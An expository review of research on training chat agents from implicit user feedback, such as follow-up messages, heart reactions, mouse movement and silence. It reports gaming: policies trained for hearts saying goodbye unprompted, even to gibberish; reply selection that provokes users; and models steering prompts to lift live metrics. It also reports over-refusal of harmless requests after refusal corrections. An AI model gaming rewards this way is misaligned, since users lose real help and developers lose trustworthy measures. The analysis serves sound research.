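The prompt gives GPT-4o the user's first request and the current message but not the agent's reply, so GPT-4o cannot check whether the reply fell short. In one conversation, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, and their method treats the first reply as unsatisfactory. But a user who liked the first answer might well ask the same thing. The 26.51 percent probably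 includes many such cases, so it is not a rate of complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues use five narrower categories. Four are negative: the user rephrases the request, points out an error and says how to fix it, points out an error without saying how to fix it, or asks for something the reply should have included. The fifth is praise or thanks. They gave whole conversations to Mixtral, an open model, and had it name the category and quote the words that expressed the feedback. A script then discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages.

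Labelling failed when the researchers replaced the categories with a prompt to find signs of satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5. None of the 693 passages Mixtral produced matched the human labels. It often picked out the user's original request, which came before there was any reply to react to. The researchers also couldn't use the model's confidence scores to remove bad labels, because it gave more than 96 percent of them the top score.

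Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, kept the five categories but labelled every follow-up message, including those with no feedback, in 109 conversations. They also added worked examples to the prompt and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Three measures help compare these schemes. Precision is the share of the model's feedback labels that are correct. Recall is the share of real feedback that the model finds. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

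| | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement on whether a message has feedback (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Human agreement on the category | 79% of the cases both found | Kappa of 0.60 |
| Model's precision | 43% | 61% |
| Model's recall | 58% | 36% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because the two groups scored their models on different data and Don-Yehiya and colleagues required the model to quote roughly the right words. When Liu and colleagues ran both prompts on the same data with the same model, the older prompt had higher precision (76 percent) but lower recall (27 percent). Some of the errors are debatable. In one case, a user asked an agent how it works and then whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labelled the second question as a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it as a new request.

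GPT-4 did better in the WildFeedback project, where Shi and colleagues measured 83.3 percent precision and 48.4 percent recall for signs of dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the sentiment of each follow-up message. It rated about 7 percent of all turns negative and 1 percent positive. At first it often labelled pasted error logs as anger, so the researchers had a model remove the logs and then scored what the developer had written. In a sample of 50 messages per category, people agreed with 85 percent of the negative labels, 69 percent of the positive ones and 75 percent of the neutral ones. If the messages were sampled by the model's labels, as seems likely, about a quarter of the "neutral" messages contained a reaction that it missed. Because most messages were labelled neutral, the missed reactions would outnumber the detected ones.

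### Why rare complaints produce many false labels

If a classifier misses a complaint, the developer loses some data, but a false complaint label can teach the model to avoid a good reply. The share of complaint labels that are false depends heavily on how common real complaints are. Suppose a log has 10,000 follow-up messages, of which 300 are complaints, and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on both complaints and other messages. It correctly labels 270 complaints, but also labels 970 of the other 9,700 messages as complaints. Of the 1,240 messages it labels as complaints, 78 percent are wrongly labelled.

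The same classifier looks much better on a log where complaints are common. All the rates in this table are invented.

| Real complaints in 10,000 follow-ups | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 700 | 79% |

In general, if complaints make up a share $b$ of messages, and the classifier flags a share $t$ of complaints and a share $f$ of everything else, then

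$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is small, reducing $f$ matters most. If the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it finds only 60 percent of the 300 complaints but wrongly flags only 1 percent of other messages, it produces 180 correct complaint labels and 97 false ones. Precision rises from 22 to 65 percent, but the classifier misses 90 more complaints than before. The stricter classifier is usually still the better choice when there are a million conversations to draw on.

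A developer should also test a classifier on messages in their natural proportions. Liu and colleagues' prompt had a precision of 100 percent on short excerpts that earlier annotators had picked out for containing feedback, but only 61 percent on complete conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that noisy labels can still be useful. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open pre-trained model, on about 8,400 replies that had apparently drawn praise. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 78 percent of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave 75 percent, so most of the gain came from training on any chat data. With two reward models as judges instead, the advantage of the praised replies was 4 and 6 points. Further training that used complaints as negative examples added 1 to 4 points, depending on whether GPT-4 or a reward model was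 the judge. These gains are modest given that the researchers extracted 174,000 cases of feedback, though they used only part of them.

### When users give feedback, and whether its content helps

Liu and colleagues found that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the share was already high at the second message (30 of 34). These rates are uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. The counts by turn show feedback in 271 of 327 follow-ups, but the averages in a table of classification accuracy are only possible if about three-quarters of the messages had none. If the three-quarters figure is right, a classifier that always answered "no feedback" would have beaten GPT-4o-mini's 55 percent accuracy at sorting messages into positive feedback,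 negative feedback and no feedback.

The researchers also asked whether users complain because their own requests are poor. They scored requests on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests. In WildChat, the two groups scored almost the same. Poor requests may explain some complaints on a site where people go to test models, but not in ordinary use. Refusals explain few complaints, since refusals made up less than 3 percent of replies and were about as common whatever the user's reaction.

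Praise is a more serious problem because the requests that led to it in LMSYS-Chat-1M had the lowest average quality, at 0.18. Many came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model and praised it to encourage more harmful output. In WildChat, requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, at 0.33, but they fell below random requests when the creativity score was excluded. Requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic in both collections.

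Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that the user complained. From each collection, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write a better reply for each, either a fresh reply based only on the original request or an informed reply based also on the old reply and the complaint. They fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral, both with about 7 billion parameters, to give the new replies to the original requests. They then tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users.

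| Source of logs and model | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on replies informed by the content of complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score. It left Vicuna below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any of this training. The best WildBench results came from training on fresh replies to randomly chosen requests, which uses no feedback.

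Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Targeted corrections may help only on easier tasks, or training a model to guess what users have left unsaid may make it follow clear instructions less closely. The second seems more convincing. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis, the model learns to add the label without being asked. That guess may be welcome after a short, vague request, and MT-Bench questions average 92 tokens. WildBench questions average 499 tokens and often spell out what the user wants, so additions are more likely to get in the way.

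A comparison of the training replies fits this explanation. When a reward model was given only the original request, it preferred the informed reply to the fresh one 19 percent of the time for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9 percent for WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48 and 44 percent. Both figures are still below half, which suggests another possible cause. GPT-4o-mini was revising a weaker model's text and may have kept some of its faults. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

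### Mouse movement and gaze

Some researchers have looked for signals that require nothing from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to ask chat agents about topics the workers wanted to learn about. The final dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 workers. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character of the text they were looking at. In 695 cases, the worker saw two replies side by side and chose the better one.

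Reward models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The agents were all strong, and the workers knew little about the topics, so the two replies were often hard to tell apart. A model that also used reading behaviour reached 64 percent. Its most useful features included how long workers spent on each reply and how far they read, since people tended to finish the reply they liked. Accuracy fell to 61 percent without mouse data, but only to 63 percent without gaze data. On long replies, workers had to move the mouse over the text to scroll, so it roughly followed their eyes.

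The 64 percent is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 best features using all the data, including the cases they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 percent. An improvement of about six points is still substantial for data that users produce without extra effort.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. Training on predictions from text alone raised the replies' scores from an LLM judge by 0.12 points on a 10-point scale, compared with before this step. When the predictions included mouse data but not gaze, the gain was 0.35. Adding gaze reduced it to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates were noisy. Training on the workers' actual choices gave a gain of only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the choices lacking the predictions' confidence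 levels, which let the training give more weight to clear cases.

A company could already record mouse movements on its website, but a live product would differ from the study. The workers had agreed to the recording, calibrated their webcams and usually compared two replies. Most users see one reply at a time, often on a phone with no mouse, where the company would have to track scrolling instead. Reading behaviour also reveals more than approval. A user who lingers over one line in a reply about symptoms may expose a worry they never typed. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users without consent.

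The reward model also cannot score a reply that nobody has read, so a developer would have to keep monitoring users to get new recordings for each round of training. Rewarding reading time might also teach the policy to write replies that take longer to read. In this experiment, the models trained on mouse data wrote shorter replies instead, but they went through only one round.

### Silence, changed subjects and missing users

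Most replies get no rating, and many conversations just stop. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, say praise is scarce because users often leave once they are satisfied. Users leave for both reasons, and the log looks the same either way. Counting silence as approval therefore rewards replies so bad that the user gave up, while counting it as disapproval penalises replies that settled the question at once.

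A change of subject is just as ambiguous. *TRACE* treats an abrupt change as a sign that the user may have given up, though a weaker sign than leaving. In the WildChat classification, new requests make up over half of all follow-ups, and many must come from people who got what they needed.

*A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), a paper on voice assistants, recommends combining users' behaviour with signals from the system, such as error messages and slow responses. A user who leaves straight after an error message has probably not been helped. Whether people come back is a weak clue. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the sentiment of a developer's messages in one month and whether that developer used the assistant in the next.

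Asking users directly is more reliable. In the data behind *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), ChatGPT users marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 percent came right after such a reply, and some of these may show no sign of annoyance. The rate in ordinary use may well be lower, because the dataset includes only conversations in which users reported a bad reply.

The people who volunteer feedback also differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (*Constraining Participation*, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, mostly young and male. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people with previous experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was not knowing they could. The researchers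 aimed to recruit people who had given feedback, so the survey cannot show how many users never do.

A developer could correct for some of this by asking a small random sample of users for ratings and leaving other users' silence unlabelled. The sample has to be small because earlier research, cited by Chang and colleagues, suggests that frequent requests for feedback lower satisfaction. Some of the sampled users will still not answer, and they may be the same people who never use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

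## Reward models learned from user reactions

A logged reaction is evidence only about the reply that prompted it, but reinforcement learning also needs scores for the new replies that the policy keeps writing. Researchers have trained models to predict how users would react, and have used the predictions to train or steer chat agents. The agents usually get more of the targeted reaction, but some have learned to provoke users or to say goodbye too early.

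### Laughter, sentiment and the limits of a fixed log

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a website where people could chat with more than 40 small dialogue models. They collected 14,232 pairs of a user message and a reply, and later calculated rewards from the text. A reply got a higher reward if the user then wrote something cheerful, typed more words or laughed (measured by counting occurrences of "ha"). It also got a higher reward if it resembled the user's message in meaning or asked a question.

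In a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) gathered 45,179 pairs and tested 30 possible rewards. They kept eight that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies, although earlier researchers had treated it as a sign of engagement.

In both studies, the policy learned from the log alone, with no chance to try out replies on people. The method was Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will eventually follow if the agent chooses a particular next token. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the token and $s'$ for the text after adding it. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus a discounted version of the best estimate for the next step:

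$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy. Suppose all 20,000 tokens in the models' vocabulary are equally good in some position, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest estimate will then be about four points too high. A policy that learns from a fixed log can't try the overrated token on users, get a poor reaction and correct its estimate. The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier tokens, because each estimate is built on the next. The overrated replies tend to be ones that the log hardly covers.

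Jaques and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They took five estimates from the network, each with a different random part switched off, and used the lowest. They also added a KL penalty for moving away from the pre-trained language model. Their setting corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2, so a token that is a hundred times less likely than another under the pre-trained model needs about nine more points of reward to be worth choosing.

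Without the penalty, the policy asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its sentences were mostly plausible and its tone became cheerful and polite. In the 2020 study, 80 paid workers chatted with the models and rated them on five seven-point scales.

| Policy | Total rating (5 to 35) | Rating for variety (1 to 7) | Laughter, sentiment and similar signals from users (standardised) |
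|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without a KL penalty | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 12.2 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Smoother variant of Q-learning with a KL penalty | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |

The penalty clearly helped, but people still preferred the model trained without reinforcement learning. The policies trained with it drew more laughter and positive sentiment but got worse ratings, so the reward was not a reliable measure of what people thought of the conversation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small, which led the policies to repeat the few kinds of exchange that had received high rewards in it.

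Both studies conclude that signals in users' messages work better than the upvote and downvote buttons, which people rarely pressed, but the evidence is mixed. In 2019, a model trained only on user sentiment got a total rating of 15.4, against 13.0 for one trained only on votes. In 2020, with a different underlying model, the sentiment-trained version scored 14.4 and the vote-trained version 14.5.

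### Long messages, joyful messages and provocation

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) drew on far more data, using logs Meta had released from BlenderBot, a public chat agent, with 3.1 million replies from August 2022 to January 2023. For each of several signals, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and a reply whether the user's next message would show that signal. The agent, which was not retrained, wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

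Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original agent's in 200 conversations, choosing the more sensible, engaging and friendly one. The table gives the lead, which is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 90 percent of the time.

| Signal the classifier predicts | Lead over the original agent | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
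|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes back at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The 12-point lead came from predicting long messages. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns a conversation would have, but their classifiers were right less than 60 percent of the time on a balanced test, and they dropped that signal. The closest measure they kept was whether the user writes back at all. It brought no improvement and produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies provoke people into answering. A furious 30-word message also counts as a success for the long-message signal, which may explain why unfriendly replies increased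 there too.

Requiring joy as well as a minimum length halved the share of controversial replies, from 17 to 8.5 percent. With 200 replies per condition, the number fell from 34 to 17, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 34 to 49 for the write-back signal is less certain. However, Pang and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

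These effects are fairly mild for a method that rewards provocation, probably because the original agent might have written any of the replies anyway. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the original agent. The classifiers were also weak, with accuracies between 60 and 76 percent, and Pang and colleagues warn that a policy trained against them might learn to exploit their errors.

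### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues took that further step in the Meta AI app, in a project they call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. They first looked for a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction, which they judged by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. One signal they considered was the heart that users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it, which happens on about 0.1 percent of the agent's messages.

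Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. The analysis controlled for some differences between users, including how many messages they sent on the first day, but people who like the app may both give more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction this rare. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest increase Meta later achieved, from 0.1 to 0.128 percent of messages, would raise the odds by only about 0.02 percent.

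The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that outputs the probability that a reply receives a heart. Its input is up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply. The training set had a million examples, each labelled 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 if it did not. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 examples would have been positive, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10 percent.

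This inflates the model's scores. In the training data there is one heart for every nine replies without one, whereas in the app there is one for every 999. The odds in training are therefore 111 times too high. To turn a score $s$ into a realistic probability $p$, one divides the odds by 111:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training data. Dividing those odds by 111 gives 1 to 111, or a probability of about 0.9 percent.

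| Score from the reward model | Probability of a heart in the app |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction doesn't change the order of replies, so it doesn't affect which one the policy picks as the best of several. But it matters when a developer averages scores to predict how many hearts a new model will get. Suppose one model's replies all score 0.5, while half of another's score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the corrected heart rates are 0.9 percent and 3.8 percent.

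### What a missing heart means

The 0 label counts silence as a negative, although a silent user may be satisfied. The reward model therefore predicts whether a reply will get a heart, which depends on the user's habits as well as on approval. If people who chat for company give a heart to one good reply in 200, and people who fix spreadsheets give a heart to one in 5,000, the model will learn to score companionable replies about 25 times as high as spreadsheet help on the realistic scale.

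Part of this bias disappears in training, because the policy's candidate replies all answer the same message from the same user. But some kinds of reply attract more hearts than others that are just as good. Han and colleagues found that hearts often went to encouraging messages and to messages that ended a conversation warmly.

Researchers can try to model the missing reactions explicitly. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that allows for some users being satisfied without reacting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, it achieved an $R^2$ of 0.787, where 1 means perfect prediction. When the researchers instead counted no unlabelled replies as positive, $R^2$ fell to 0.685. Accuracy also dropped when they ignored that some replies were more likely than others to get a reaction.

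Han and colleagues tested a related worry, that hearts come from separate conversations instead of comparisons between two replies. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies, randomly removed one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model to label the remaining replies as preferred or rejected. It was only about 3 percent worse at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the intact pairs. This suggests that losing the pairing does little harm. However, someone had judged every reply in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of users who stay silent.

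Refusals also rarely get hearts, even when the agent is right to refuse. The researchers tried filtering out examples that would teach the reward model to dislike refusals, but the bias hardly changed. They left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the finished model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85 percent of the time. A model could do fairly well on this test only by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. The finished model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

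The researchers also checked whether the reward model could predict the results of live tests. For each of ten earlier versions of the agent, they averaged the model's scores for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the averages with changes in how often users reacted with a heart during A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to get heart reactions, so this check could not reveal reward hacking.

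### Training for hearts, helpfulness and safety together

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Han and colleagues trained it on three tasks, helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own prompts and reward model. For each prompt the policy wrote four replies, and training made the best-scoring one more likely, under a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version.

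The researchers then assigned Meta AI users at random to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
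| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, so only differences between its scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the baseline's 0.25-point lead over the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52 percent of the time. So the loss from moderate training looks small, and the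 loss from aggressive training is noticeable but not dramatic.

The claim that the method maintains safety is less convincing. Violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, or more than a tenth of the baseline rate. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the rise may be partly noise. But it fits the researchers' observation that the heart and safety rewards tended to conflict.

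### Why the agent kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, which people often use to close a conversation. The policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, a user greets the agent, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time.

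Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking in the aggressive version but no such repetition in the moderate one. Still, well over half of the rise in "bye" was already present at the moderate weight. Both versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did. Some users are probably glad to lose a routine "How can I help you further?" The change is more troubling in a sample exchange where the user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the version with the higher heart score replaces the question with a list of resources.

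Goodbyes explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If each added "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, as in the training data, goodbyes would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts the aggressive version gained per million prompts. The rest probably came from its warmer tone. This makes the problem harder to fix, because developers can't simply search for unnecessary warmth as they can for unnecessary goodbyes.

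Using separate prompt sets may have made the hacking easier. In Han and colleagues' setup, the heart model scores replies to one set of prompts and the helpfulness model scores replies to another. If a greeting appears only among the heart model's prompts, a reply that says goodbye early isn't penalized for being unhelpful.

At present, the policy can give up some helpfulness to get more hearts. For future work, Han and colleagues propose rewarding a reply for its heart score only if the helpfulness model also rates it highly. A goodbye to someone who is leaving would then qualify, but a goodbye in answer to gibberish would not. The change seems sensible, although it would do little about excessive cheerfulness in otherwise helpful replies, and it depends on a helpfulness model that a policy could also learn to exploit.

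Han and colleagues' score for hearts would not have revealed the problem, because the aggressive version had the highest average of the three. They recommend using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

### How reliable the live test is

The reported p-values are 0.034 for the 9.7 percent gain and about 4 in a billion for the 28 percent gain. Both come from a test that treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user sends many prompts. Someone who likes giving hearts may give ten in an afternoon, and those ten hearts contain much less information than single hearts from ten people.

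Statisticians correct for this with a factor that depends on $m$, the number of prompts per user, and $\rho$, the correlation between the reactions of the same user:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{naive variance} \times \left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

If the factor is larger than about 1.17, the moderate version's gain is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 is enough to exceed that value. Even on the naive calculation, the confidence interval for this gain runs from below 1 percent to almost 19 percent. The 28 percent gain is probably real, because it would stay significant until the factor reached about 9.

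The prompts users send also depend on the model's earlier replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model can improve on a live metric by leading users to send prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better. A warmer agent may attract more chat about relationships, where heart reactions are common. Users may also react to a new personality because it is new, and stop once they get used to it.

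Early goodbyes could affect the measure even more directly, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If a conversation with one heart ends after eight prompts instead of ten, its rate rises by a quarter. There is no evidence that this happened on a large scale, but hearts per user or per day would have been a safer measure. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals to explore next, but caution that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies.

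A later production system, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), gives user reactions a smaller role. It trains engaging chat characters with a reward that combines several models. The main one learns from preference data, whose quality the developers can control. Models of user behaviour only supplement it because, according to the paper, signals from live users remained noisy despite extensive filtering.

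### WildReward: graded labels from follow-up messages

Few researchers outside large companies have access to users' heart reactions. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead trained reward models on the text of users' follow-up messages in WildChat-4.8M. The resulting models, called WildReward, score a reply from 1 to 4.

The researchers kept English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images, web searches or missing documents. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then sorted each follow-up message into one of five categories.

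| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Correction of an error | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Clear satisfaction | "Perfect answer." | 4 |

About 1 percent of a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups contained praise, which was as scarce as in earlier counts. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues looked for neutral messages within two turns of a positive one on a similar topic, and counted those as positive too. They checked 20 of these and agreed with 18 of them. This added about 12,300 examples, increasing the positive set by 29 percent. They also looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels. The final dataset has 186,000 replies.

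Peng and colleagues present these labels as feedback from users, but some may reflect gpt-oss-120b's own opinion of the reply. When a user's message is unclear, the model's instructions allow it to judge the reply itself, marking it as positive if it seems correct and helpful and as a rejection if it seems misleading or unsafe. A neutral message such as "What is the formula for X?" can therefore be labeled as praise or criticism. The paper does not report how many labels came from this rule, so it is unclear how much of what WildReward learned came from users.

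### Training on ordered categories

The four scores have an order but no natural spacing. Being satisfied is better than being engaged, but nobody can say by how much. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, which turns the score into three yes-or-no questions: is the score above 1, above 2 and above 3? With $x$ standing for the conversation and the reply, and $y$ for the label, the loss is

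$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is the expected score:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on the three questions. The reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. If the user was positively engaged, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is $-(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9)$, or 0.72. The loss would be 1.13 if the true label were a correction, 2.92 for clear satisfaction and 3.32 for a rejection. The loss grows as the prediction gets further from the true label, which would not necessarily happen if the model treated the four categories as unrelated.

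The scores are also meant to be comparable across conversations. With a reward model trained on pairs of replies, a score of 2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. On 948 held-out WildChat replies, WildReward separated well-received replies from badly received ones much better than conventional reward models did. But the test favoured WildReward, because the labels came from a simplified version of the procedure that produced its training data.

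Peng and colleagues go too far when they argue that a yes-or-no classifier like Meta's cannot rank replies and so cannot serve as a reward model. Such a classifier outputs a probability that can be used to rank replies, and Meta's experiment with the Anthropic data found only a small loss of accuracy. Four grades probably carry more information than two, but Peng and colleagues did not train a two-grade version for comparison.

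### Benchmark results against conventional reward models

Most benchmarks for reward models show the model two replies and measure how often it scores the better one higher. Random guessing scores 50 percent. In PPE Correctness, the model instead chooses among several replies. Peng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight reward models trained on preference pairs. The table shows the larger version alongside one model of similar size and the strongest large model.

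| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 80.4 | 92.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 | 70.2 |

WildReward scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench and on PPE Correctness. Both test whether a reward model prefers accurate content, and the hard part of RM-Bench also tests whether an attractive style misleads it. Peng and colleagues think WildReward did well because users complain about long, wrong answers. On RewardBench, WildReward beat only one of the eight conventional models.

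The comparison does not isolate the effect of the user data. The conventional models mostly date from 2024 and are built on older language models, while Qwen3 came out in 2025. A reward model built on Qwen3 and trained on ordinary preference pairs might do just as well, but Peng and colleagues did not test one. They also cite a newer version of Skywork-Reward, one of the conventional models, but tested only the older one. Some of the accuracy may also come from gpt-oss-120b's judgements of unclear messages.

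The 572 corrected refusals make up only about 0.3 percent of the data, but they had a large effect on when the smaller version of WildReward favoured a refusal. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it is harmless. With the corrections, the model was right on 90.4 percent of the dangerous requests and 72.0 percent of the harmless ones. Without them, it was right on 28.5 and 97.0 percent. Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement on dangerous requests, but the corrections also made the model favour refusing harmless requests much more often.

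In another experiment, they compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users consistently produced a better reward model, which matches what Jin and colleagues found for rewrites.

### Using WildReward to train a policy

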